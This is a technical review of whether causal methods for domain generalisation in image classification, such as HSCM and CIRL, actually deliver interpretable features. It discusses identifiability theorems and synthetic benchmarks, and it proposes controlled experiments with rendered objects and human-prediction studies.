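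HSCM measures the effects of noise, rotation and other edits, which provides interventional evidence. This evidence does not show how much the network relies on shape as a whole, because rotating or shearing an object keeps most of its shape.

Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions also have limits. If replacing a component changes the output, that component is enough to shift the behaviour, but others may be able to do the same. The finding also holds only for the kinds of input tested. They cite studies in which probes, simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's features, stop working when the distribution shifts. This is a central problem for domain generalisation, because an explanation checked on photographs may be wrong for sketches.

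Counterfactual claims are the hardest to support. It is easy to rerun a classifier with fixed weights on the same photograph with the features of one branch replaced. It is harder to find out how the network would have classified this giraffe if it had no patches, because someone has to decide what the picture would then look like, including whether the animal's colour and the shading of its neck would stay the same.

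Claims stronger than the evidence supports are common across interpretability research. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of the causal ladder, but they acknowledge that some authors may use these verbs loosely by convention. The figure is therefore a rough guide to how often readers could misunderstand the claims, not a count of false findings.

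### Why a feature may have no fixed meaning

Even evidence at the right level is not enough if several answers fit it equally well. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one answer, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. For image models, the question is whether the data determine what each learned feature represents.

Without further assumptions, structural causal models do not make the learned features interpretable. As with the ideal version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a later stage of the network can undo any reversible mixing of the features, so Joshi and colleagues note that a low error does not show what each feature means.

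Requiring the features to be independent does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose two hidden factors, size $u$ and hue $v$, are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Define two mixtures:

$$u' = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v' = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt 2}$$

The factors $u'$ and $v'$ are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A model that starts from them can recover size and hue by the same two formulas and then draw the picture. It therefore generates the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images can show which pair of factors is real.

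In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that for any model that separates independent factors, infinitely many others fit the images equally well but mix every factor with every other. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method to how well a model separated the factors. Without labels for the factors, they could not reliably identify the models that had separated them well.

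The theorem concerns learning from unlabelled images without other constraints, so it does not rule out HSCM or CIRL. Joshi and colleagues argue that the missing information must come from somewhere. In HSCM it comes from the extractors, which define colour, texture and shape in advance. CIRL uses class labels and edited copies of images, but these still allow the rotations that leave its factorisation loss unchanged.

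Variation in the data can also supply the information, if the factors vary separately. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method recovers a mixture of the two. The PACS domains have this problem, because going from a photograph to a sketch removes most of the colour and texture at once.

### What augmentation can isolate

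Pairs of images make a positive result possible. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that an image is $x = f(c, s)$, where $c$ is content and $s$ is style. An augmentation produces a second image $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$ with the same content and a different style. A network $g$ then learns to minimise

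$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x) \rVert^2 - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The first term makes the features of the two images match. The second term, $H$, is the entropy of the features, which is highest when they are spread evenly over their possible values. This term prevents the network from giving the same output for every image.

The theorem states that any network with the lowest possible value of this objective has features $g(x) = h(c)$, where $h$ is reversible. The features then contain all the information about content and nothing else. It depends on several conditions:

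- The function $f$ is smooth and reversible, so different combinations of content and style always give different images.
- Content and style vary continuously, and every combination of them can occur.
- The augmentation never changes content, and every style variable has some chance of changing, including by small amounts.
- The network has as many outputs as there are content variables, the data are unlimited and training finds the true optimum.

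The proof starts from a function that depends only on content and spreads its values perfectly evenly. This function achieves both complete agreement and the highest entropy, so every other optimal network must also achieve both. If such a network's output depended on style, some augmentations would change it, and agreement would not be complete. The even spread then ensures that the network does not map different contents to the same output.

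This theorem allows style to depend on content, so it covers cases where giraffes usually appear on grass. This improves on the equations behind CIRL, in which style and content are independent.

The theorem offers only a limited guarantee of interpretability. Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that content means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. Amplitude mixing preserves the outlines of both the giraffe and the savannah, so both count as content, and even an ideal network would keep the savannah. The theorem also isolates content only as a block. Within the block, $h$ can mix neck, legs and pose in any reversible way, so no single feature has to represent any of them.

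Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common augmentations on Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated images of seven classes of object with known positions and colours. They trained a network on pairs of images, then tried to predict the object's class and other properties from the network's features. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the class at random would score 0.14.

| Difference between the two images | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
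|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rotation of the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New hues chosen in the graphics program | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

When small crops were the only augmentation, the features captured the background colour perfectly but the class no better than chance. Cropping changes neither, so both count as content and in theory the features should keep them, but the network used background colour as a shortcut. Adding colour distortion made the background colour vary, and the features then captured the class.

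In the last row, the graphics program changes the hidden variables directly, as the theorem assumes, and the class score was 1.00 for every such change. Edits to finished images fit the assumptions less well. For example, colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the graphics program never would, and rotating an image changes the object's position as well as its orientation.

Two results from simpler synthetic data affect how to test a model like HSCM. When style depended on content, the learned features predicted style with a score of 0.80, even though they had isolated content almost perfectly. Reading colour from HSCM's shape branch therefore does not prove that colour leaked in, because shape and colour may be correlated. A fair test has to vary them separately. When the network had more outputs than there were content variables, the spare ones encoded style. Nobody knows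 how many content variables PACS has, so there is no way to choose the right number of outputs for it.

### How later methods borrow the theorem

Chen, Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to argue that their early-branching network can identify the causal features of an image. They accept that the usual constraint, which requires causal and domain features to be independent, is not enough to identify them, because several choices of causal features can produce the same data. They therefore add augmented copies of each image and a loss that makes the object features consistent between copies.

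Their objective replaces the entropy term with the ordinary classification loss. They argue that this does not weaken identifiability, because labels also help to purify the causal features.

A simple case shows that the replacement weakens the result. Suppose an image's content consists of the species and the pose, and the features record only the species. The features are consistent across copies and classify every image correctly, so neither loss penalises them. But because they omit the pose, no reversible function connects them to the content. The entropy term would have penalised this omission. If the features are perfectly consistent, they may still be free of the styles that the augmentation varies, so half of the theorem's conclusion can hold, and that may be all a user needs for classification.

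The augmentation may also break a condition of the theorem, which requires small changes of style as well as large ones. It draws new values for the mean and spread of the network's early features from a normal distribution fitted to the current batch. To make the new styles distinct, Chen, Zhang and colleagues accept only values whose probability density is below 0.0001. When this threshold excludes styles close to the average, an image with an average style never receives a small change.

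The independence measure used by Chen, Zhang and colleagues also detects only correlation, because they compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion with a linear kernel to save computation. With a rich enough kernel, the criterion is zero only when the variables are independent, as Behnam and Wang state for the version they use.

The theorem therefore does not establish what the features represent. This does not affect the method's accuracy, which averaged 82.4% on PACS with ResNet-18, compared with 79.8% for ERM under the same protocol.

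The theorem does not guarantee that CIRL isolates content either. CIRL's factorisation loss has nearly the same form as the Barlow Twins loss, and von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the function in their proof is also optimal for Barlow Twins. However, a network might be optimal for that loss without isolating content.

### A test on a simple optical device

Theorems of this kind assume ideal data. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests methods with such guarantees on a real device whose causes are known. A computer controls the red, green and blue brightness of a light source and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of two polarising filters. A camera photographs the light that gets through, and other sensors record its intensity and the angles. The methods have to recover the five settings from the recordings.

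The physics is simple. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0$$

where $\beta_0$ is a small constant for light that the filters fail to block. Different settings always produce different images, and an ordinary network trained with the correct answers can read all five from a photograph. Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator of the device, to find out whether a method fails because of real-world noise or for some other reason.

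The study tested one method from each of three families on the kind of data that method requires. The first method uses images from before and after interventions on each setting. Its features had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones. On real images, it also returned a very different causal graph from each of five random starting points. Noise probably explains the poorer results on real images, since it is the main difference between the two datasets.

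The second method looks for what several kinds of recording have in common. It recovered the light's colour from photographs and light sensors, but failed to recover the filter angles from photographs and angle sensors, even though the angle sensors report them almost directly. The part of the network that processes photographs had not picked up the angles. The third method, CITRIS, uses image sequences and a record of which setting changed at each step. Its features were almost unrelated to the settings they were supposed to represent, with average scores of 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, where 1 is perfect.

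The second and third methods did about equally badly on simulated data, so real-world noise can't be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues tried many configurations, reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and consulted developers of the methods, but they could not rule out that a different architecture or more data would help. They also chose how the device's five settings were statistically related, so the device tests assumptions about how causes produce images, but not whether real causes are related in the way the methods assume.

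The paper was later corrected after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who also co-authored the content and style theorem. The corrections clarify that different settings give different images and fix a statement about one of the scores. The paper still concludes that none of the methods consistently recovered the settings.

The test did not include CIRL or HSCM, but it is relevant to them because the three methods it tested have stronger theory behind them and the device is much simpler than an ordinary photograph. If a proof of identifiability does not ensure that a method finds the causes in practice, a causal diagram without such a proof is even weaker evidence that it does.

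Later work on the same device has not overturned these findings. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) set the easier task of picking out, from 11 named and measured variables, the five settings that affect an infrared sensor. FAIR, a neural network method for finding invariant predictors, identified none of the five, possibly because its objective is difficult to optimise.

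### What an explicit graph adds

A correct graph can improve an explanation when the variables are known. In *FADO* (2026), one of the optical device's sensors has a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome but no effect on it, because both respond to the same controls. TreeSHAP, a popular technique that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, ranked this sensor as the most important. Back-door adjustment with the device's published graph correctly found that the sensor had little or no effect.

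TreeSHAP, however, helps explain why a model made a prediction, and a model may well rely on a sensor that tracks the outcome so closely. The adjustment is for finding out what affects the light in the device, which can't be done without the graph. Researchers could check the device's graph by turning the controls, but nobody has checked HSCM's graph in a comparable way.

Even an unchecked graph is useful because it makes assumptions explicit, so other people can criticise them. Behnam and Wang describe a hospital where a disease causes the symptoms, a biomarker shares a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond both to the disease and to its unrecorded severity. Each relation calls for a different invariance. If the designer draws these relations as arrows, a doctor who knows that one is wrong can point to it. The doctor could not do this if the assumptions appeared only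 as a penalty in the training code.

HSCM's graph is open to criticism in the same way. It has no arrow from context to shape, and measuring the body proportions of horses in photographs and in cartoons would test whether it needs one. FACT relies on similar intuitions about style and content but has no graph, so it offers no equally definite claim to test.

This does make the designers' reasoning more open, but it falls short of the interpretability promised for causal methods. A critic who proved that the arrow was needed would still not know whether the trained network recognises a cartoon horse by its outline, colour or mane.

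## Controlled tests that would separate the claims

To find out whether a network recognises a cartoon horse by its outline, colour or mane, an experimenter needs pictures in which these vary separately. Photographs seldom meet this requirement, but computer graphics and image generators can produce pictures that do.

### Datasets with known attributes

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built Trifeature, a set of 100,000 simple pictures that contains every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify the pictures by one attribute at a time, then measured how well a linear classifier could read each attribute from a network's features. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was much easier to read from the trained network. When shape and texture predicted it equally well, shape was easier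 to read. In networks with random weights, colour was also the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

In a test on strings of ones and zeros, a small network relied more on an easy feature that was 80% accurate than on a difficult one that was 90% accurate. A network may therefore rely on colour because it is easy to extract, whatever role colour has in a causal graph. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) uses a similar design, in which colour, shape and scale predict the label equally well in training but conflict in the test images.

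Trifeature comes closest to what a test of HSCM needs, because any of the three attributes can be the label. But Hermann and Lampinen tested ordinary networks and kept the correlations between attributes the same in training and validation.

Causal3DIdent, the rendered dataset of von Kügelgen and colleagues, has a known causal graph in which an object's colour can depend on its class and surroundings. Hares, for example, tend to take on the hues of the background and the spotlight. The dataset is good for testing what an edit preserves, but its classes differ in shape, and texture is not one of its variables, so researchers can't use it to test what happens when texture defines the class. Two more flexible tools are *PUG* (2023), which uses a video-game engine and lets researchers choose the object and background with a short program, and *CAUSAL3D* (2025), which renders scenes that follow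 causal relations chosen in advance, some of them invented.

*Spawrious* uses an image generator to make 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. In its one-to-one tests, each breed appears mostly against its own background (97% of the time in one training domain and 87% in the other), and the pairing changes at test. In its many-to-many tests, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap them with the other two breeds at test. These are the average accuracies over six such tests:

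| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| CausIRL | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |

All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new images from the training distribution, so that test did not reveal these differences. CausIRL, which *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* derives from a causal model, beat ERM by 7 points, but CORAL did just as well without one. The lead over ERM may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used ERM's accuracy to classify breed and background pairings as easy, medium or hard. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) adds a similar dataset of vehicles. In both datasets the background is the misleading cue, so neither tests whether a method separates shape, texture and colour.

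Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, provide about 200,000 rendered images, along with videos, and record the true value of every hidden variable. They tested four methods that try to recover these variables from three physical scenes, such as a cylinder pressing on a spring. One score pairs each true variable with a single learned feature and averages the correlations. The best method scored 0.58, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on the true values. The same method reached 0.91 on another score, which measures how well the learned features together predict the variables. The features contained most of the information, but it was spread across them, so no single feature could be labelled as one variable.

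The three scenes did not meet every method's assumptions, and the best method improved when it received data from enough domains. In a separate test, incorrect domain labels harmed results more than removing the differences between domains did. A method that uses the causal information it receives should behave this way.

### Scoring features by intervention

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, intervene on the features themselves. They divide an image's features $z$ into segments and ask two questions about each segment $k$. Does the classifier fail if another image's values replace the segment? Does it still succeed if the segment stays and another image's values replace everything else? With $\hat y$ for the prediction, $y$ for the label and $z'$ for replacement values, the score is

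$$P\big(\hat y(z) = y,\;\; \hat y(z'_k, z_{-k}) \neq y,\;\; \hat y(z_k, z'_{-k}) = y\big)$$

where $z_{-k}$ means all the segments except $k$. A high score means that the segment is both necessary and sufficient for the classifier's correct answers. The method ranks the segments by a related score that uses the worst training domain, keeps the best few and trains a new classifier on them.

The researchers trained on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast handwritten digits, and tested on rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned ones. With three segments, their method averaged 87.4% accuracy on the new domains, compared with 57.9% for ERM and 73.0% for the next best method. The difference was largest on inverted digits (85.4% against 9.8% for ERM). On PACS, with two training domains and two test domains, the method averaged 91.4% and ERM 83.5%.

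These are large gains, but the experiments do not show that the scores caused them. The paper gives no scores for individual segments and no results for the same number of segments chosen at random. Accuracy was nearly the same with two, three or four segments (87.3%, 87.4% and 86.9%). If random segments from the same encoder also reached about 87%, the gains would be due to the encoder rather than the scores. The paper also does not report how much the results vary across training runs.

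Another problem with the ranking formula is that its optional stability term can cancel its preference for necessary segments. The formula favours these segments by subtracting the accuracy that remains after a segment is replaced, but the stability term subtracts $\lambda$ times the share of predictions that change. Suppose there is one training domain and the classifier is right on every training image. If accuracy after replacement is $a$, the two terms add up to $-a - \lambda(1-a)$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is −1 for every segment, so necessity has no effect on the ranking.

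Even a perfect ranking would measure how much the classifier relies on each segment, not whether the segment is stable across domains. A segment that records the grass under every training giraffe could be both necessary and sufficient for the classifier's correct answers. If two segments both record the neck and either is enough for a correct answer, neither is necessary, so both score zero. Tests on the digits cannot expose the first problem, because each domain transforms all ten digits in the same way and so adds no misleading cue.

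Cheng and Li recognise that a segment's scores can transfer between domains only if the segment has the same meaning in each one, and their theorem assumes that some segments mainly encode causal factors. Their experiments do not check either condition against known attributes. The segments have no names like "shape" or "colour", so a user cannot tell from high scores which attributes the classifier is using.

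### Giving a method the wrong graph

If a causal graph improves a method, a wrong graph should make it worse. Kaur and colleagues ran a small version of this test on photographs of toys, in which lighting was correlated with the toy's category and camera angle was not. Their method scored 69.6% in the test domain with the correct roles for lighting and angle, and 65.1% with those roles swapped. ERM scored 64.0%, so the wrong graph removed most of the method's advantage over ERM.

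This is the right kind of evidence, but three runs are too few to be conclusive. Each average has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the difference would have to be about 6.3 points to be significant in an ordinary t-test, and it was only 4.5.

Tests outside image classification show how errors in a causal graph can affect results. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for language models, replacing the correct graph with a randomly rewired one lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 60.9%, which was worse than using no graph. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, was tested with 25%, 50% or 75% of the graph's arrows removed, added or reversed. Removing or reversing arrows worsened its results, but adding them did little harm.

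In the second of these tests, reversing arrows did not change the results at first, because the program that calculated the effects had the true causes written into it and never read the altered graph. The researchers had to fit new equations for each wrong graph. To test HSCM, an experimenter would likewise have to change the parts of the program that treat colour, texture and shape differently, because redrawing the diagram in the paper would not affect the results.

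### A proposed experiment on accuracy

The following experiment is a proposal for finding out whether a method like HSCM owes its accuracy to its causal graph.

The researchers would render ten shapes with ten textures and ten colours, against varied backgrounds and in varied poses and lighting. As *SynCo* (2026) does with Trifeature, they would keep 200 of the 1,000 combinations out of training, so that a network could not succeed by memorising combinations. The class would depend on shape in the first of three tasks, on texture in the second and on colour in the third.

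In each task, one of the other attributes would be a misleading cue. In the shape task, for example, each shape would be matched to a colour and appear in it with probability $p$. With ten colours, $p = 0.1$ means no link between shape and colour. One pair of training domains could use $p = 0.9$ and $0.7$, and another pair $0.6$ and $0.4$. At test, the researchers would remove the link, or reverse it by giving each shape the colour matched to a different shape in training. Some versions of each task should also contain wrong labels, as Colored MNIST does, because a misleading cue can then add information about the label.

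A trained network's accuracy at different link strengths follows from two measurements. Let $a_1$ be its accuracy on objects with the matching colour and $a_0$ its accuracy on objects with any other colour, with all the other colours equally common. Then

$$A(p) = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$$

If $a_1$ is 98% and $a_0$ is 60%, accuracy is 94.2% at $p = 0.9$ and 63.8% at $p = 0.1$. The gap between $a_1$ and $a_0$ shows how much the network depends on colour. Accuracy under a reversal has to be measured separately, because a reversal pairs each shape with only one wrong colour.

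The researchers would train four versions of the method on the same images:

| Version | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| ERM on the original images | The baseline |
| The same edits with an ordinary loss | What the edits add to ERM |
| The full method | What the causal loss adds to the edits |
| The full method with the roles swapped | Whether it matters which attribute has which role |

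HSCM treats shape as stable and applies its causal loss to the colour and texture branches. Swapping the roles of shape and colour would mean applying this loss to shape and texture instead. HSCM has more edits for colour than for shape, so the original and swapped versions should use equal numbers of edits of similar strength. Otherwise, the swap would also change the amount of augmentation. CIRL has no separate attributes, but the equivalent swap would mix the phases of two images and keep the amplitudes, which would treat outlines as style.

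One swap in one task is not enough, because some role assignments might work better in every task for reasons unrelated to causes. The researchers should therefore train all nine combinations of the attribute that defines the class and the attribute that the method treats as stable. Let $A_{ij}$ be the test accuracy when attribute $i$ defines the class and the method treats $j$ as stable. The value of a correct graph is

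$$G = \frac13 \sum_i A_{ii} - \frac16 \sum_{i \neq j} A_{ij}$$

$G$ is the average accuracy with the correct graph minus the average with a wrong one. If colour is easy to learn, accuracy on the colour task rises equally for all three versions, and $G$ does not change. It also does not change if the version that treats shape as stable is 3 points better in every task. $G$ is positive only if accuracy depends on the match between the graph and the task.

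A positive $G$ could still come entirely from the choice of edits. Randomly changing colours destroys the evidence in a colour task, with or without a causal loss. So the researchers should also calculate $G$ for versions trained with an ordinary loss on the edits chosen from each graph. If the two values are equal, the graph helps to choose the edits, but the causal loss does not make further use of it. Helping to choose the edits would be a real contribution, though a designer who knew that colour was irrelevant to the task could get the same benefit without the graph.

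The number of training runs needed depends on how much accuracy varies between them. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two versions in four experiments out of five takes about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each. The standard errors in the test by Kaur and colleagues correspond to a $\sigma$ of about 2.8 points. A difference of 4.5 points would then take about 6 runs of each version to detect, and a difference of 2 points about 31. Because $G$ averages over nine combinations, estimating it takes only a quarter as many runs per combination, so eight runs of each combination, or 72 networks in total, would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

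Each run should use new starting weights, new images and a new random pairing of classes with misleading attributes, and all versions within a run should share them. Researchers should draw the pairings before any training, so that ERM's failures do not influence the choice. They should give every version the same number of tuning attempts and choose settings using only the training domains.

### A response table for the named features

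The same renderer can test whether features carry the attributes in their names. The researchers would render a scene, then render it again with one attribute changed and everything else the same, including pose and lighting. If $z_b$ is the output of branch $b$, $x_a$ is the scene with attribute $a$ changed and $x_{\text{all}}$ is the scene with all three changed, the branch's response is

$$R_{ba} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_b(x_a) - z_b(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_b(x_{\text{all}}) - z_b(x)\rVert^2}$$

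A branch that encodes only shape has a response of 1 to shape and 0 to texture and colour. If a branch adds up separate contributions from the three attributes, its responses sum to 1.

Because only one attribute changes at a time, a correlation between shape and colour in the training images can't be mistaken for colour information leaking into the "shape" features. That mistake would be possible if an observer simply read colour from those features.

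The numbers in this table are invented, to show how to read such a result for a classifier whose classes depend on shape:

| | Shape changed | Texture changed | Colour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shape" features | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "Texture" features | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "Colour" features | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Predictions that change | 70% | 40% | 5% |

The "texture" features respond mostly to texture. The "colour" features respond almost as strongly to texture as to colour, which is plausible because their branch receives scrambled images with their amplitudes intact. In the "shape" features, 40% of the response comes from the other two attributes, and nearly all of that comes from texture.

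In the last row, a perfect classifier would have 100%, 0% and 0%, because only a new shape changes the class. This classifier changes its answer for 40% of the objects when they get a new texture. The table does not show which branch is responsible, so the next step is to replace one branch's features at a time with those from the scene with the new texture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replacing the "shape" branch's features changes 28% of predictions, compared with 7% for "texture" and 3% for "colour". Most of the influence of texture would then pass through the branch named "shape".

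For HSCM, researchers can look for the source of the leak before training the classifier. If the extracted shape image changes when only the object's texture changes, the leak comes from the extractor. Some response may be legitimate, since stripes add edges inside an object and can make its outline harder to see. Researchers should decide in advance how much response they will accept, for example 0.1. They should also report each training run separately, because an average response of 0.2 could come from five runs with no leak and five with a response of 0.4.

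Replacing one branch's features gives the classifier a combination that no single picture would produce, which may make it behave strangely. The same limit applies to Cheng and Li's segments. The re-rendered pictures do not have this problem, so the last row of the table is the safer evidence about the whole model, and the replacements help to explain that row's results.

### Asking people to predict the model

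An explanation could describe the model correctly and still not help anyone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two tests of whether it helps. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input.

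The counterfactual test suits named visual attributes better than forward simulation does. An explanation such as "a long neck and brown patches" almost gives away "giraffe", so people could do well at forward simulation without learning how the model works. In the counterfactual test, they already know the model's answer for the original picture. They might see a rendered elephant, the model's correct answer and the contributions of the three branches, then have to predict the model's answer for the same elephant with a zebra's texture.

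The pictures have to include many that the model gets wrong. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted the outputs of text classifiers on examples where the classifiers were right 80% to 90% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanation and always gave the correct answer would have predicted the output just as often. If the model is right on half of the altered pictures, this strategy scores only 50%.

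A test could follow *ConSim* (2025), in which participants learn the task, study examples with the model's answers, and then predict its answers on new examples. Some studies, such as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), test the same people before and after they see the explanations. But people may improve simply through practice, so separate groups would give a clearer comparison. One group would see the pictures and the model's answers, a second would also see the correct explanations, and a third would see explanations that belong to other pictures. The third group would control for the possibility that any extra information makes people look more carefully.

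Burgert and colleagues showed each of their 20 participants only one version of each picture, so that nobody could recognise a distorted picture from having seen the original. Here, each participant should see only one change to each object. Burgert and colleagues also listed the possible answers alphabetically, using words instead of icons to avoid drawing attention to shape.

If explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 60% to 70%, detecting this reliably would take about 360 independent answers in each group. But answers from the same person tend to be alike. With 20 pictures per person and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers, the required number of answers nearly doubles, which means about 36 people per group.

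*ConSim* uses language models as a cheaper substitute for people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the answer from the input. They could help find faulty questions in a pilot study, but a claim that people can understand a model needs to be tested with people.

### Which results would count for or against each claim

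| Claim | Support | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The causal graph improves accuracy | The full method beats the edits alone, and $G$ is clearly positive | Wrong graphs do as well as the correct one |
| The method ignores misleading attributes | $a_1$ and $a_0$ are nearly equal, and accuracy survives a reversal | Accuracy falls when the link weakens or reverses |
| Each branch carries the attribute in its name | Each branch responds strongly to its own attribute and within the agreed limit to the others | Another attribute causes a large response |
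| The explanation shows what the prediction depends on | The attributes and branches it ranks highest change the prediction most | A low-ranked attribute or branch changes more predictions |
| The explanation helps people | People with correct explanations predict better than both other groups | They do no better than people with explanations of other pictures |

If the swapped graph does as well as the correct one, any improvement does not depend on the graph being correct. If both versions also beat the edits alone, the causal loss probably helps as many other penalties do, and its designers could keep it without the causal explanation.

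A statistically insignificant difference is not enough to reject a claim, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. If $G$ is 0.5 points with a margin of error of 3, the graph could add 3 points or nothing. If the margin is 0.4, the graph adds less than a point on these images, and its designers would have to argue that so small a gain matters.

HSCM might pass the test of $G$ but fail the response table if its colour and texture branches learn something useful that does not match their names. The branches might also match their names without improving accuracy. They could still be worth having if they helped people predict the model's mistakes.

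### From rendered objects to photographs

A renderer stores shape as a mesh, texture as a pattern laid over it, and colour as a setting, but a photograph does not record them separately. The fur of a long-haired dog, for example, forms part of its outline, and a change in surface pattern can alter how its shape appears. A method could separate the three attributes perfectly in rendered scenes even though a photograph of this dog has no clear boundary between them. Rendered images also cannot show whether shape is the stable cue in real collections, because the researchers decide which attribute is stable when they write the program.

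Chen, Deng and colleagues list similar limits for CausalVerse: its causal structures are handmade, it lacks natural noise such as variation between camera sensors, and models trained on it may not carry over to real settings. A network pretrained on photographs may also treat the rendering as an unfamiliar style.

Failing this test would therefore be more informative than passing it. If the branches mix shape and texture even when the two are independent and the lighting is perfect, there is little reason to trust that the branches' names describe what they encode in photographs. If they separate the two cleanly, the test still has to be repeated on harder images.

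Photographing real objects can narrow the gap between synthetic and natural images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated their experiment on more than a million real images of objects moved by a robotic arm, with every setting recorded, and found a similar trend, with some caveats. Researchers could also 3D-print a set of shapes, cover them in different patterns and colours, and photograph them with several cameras. This would add sensor noise, shadows and imperfect paint while keeping the attributes independent.
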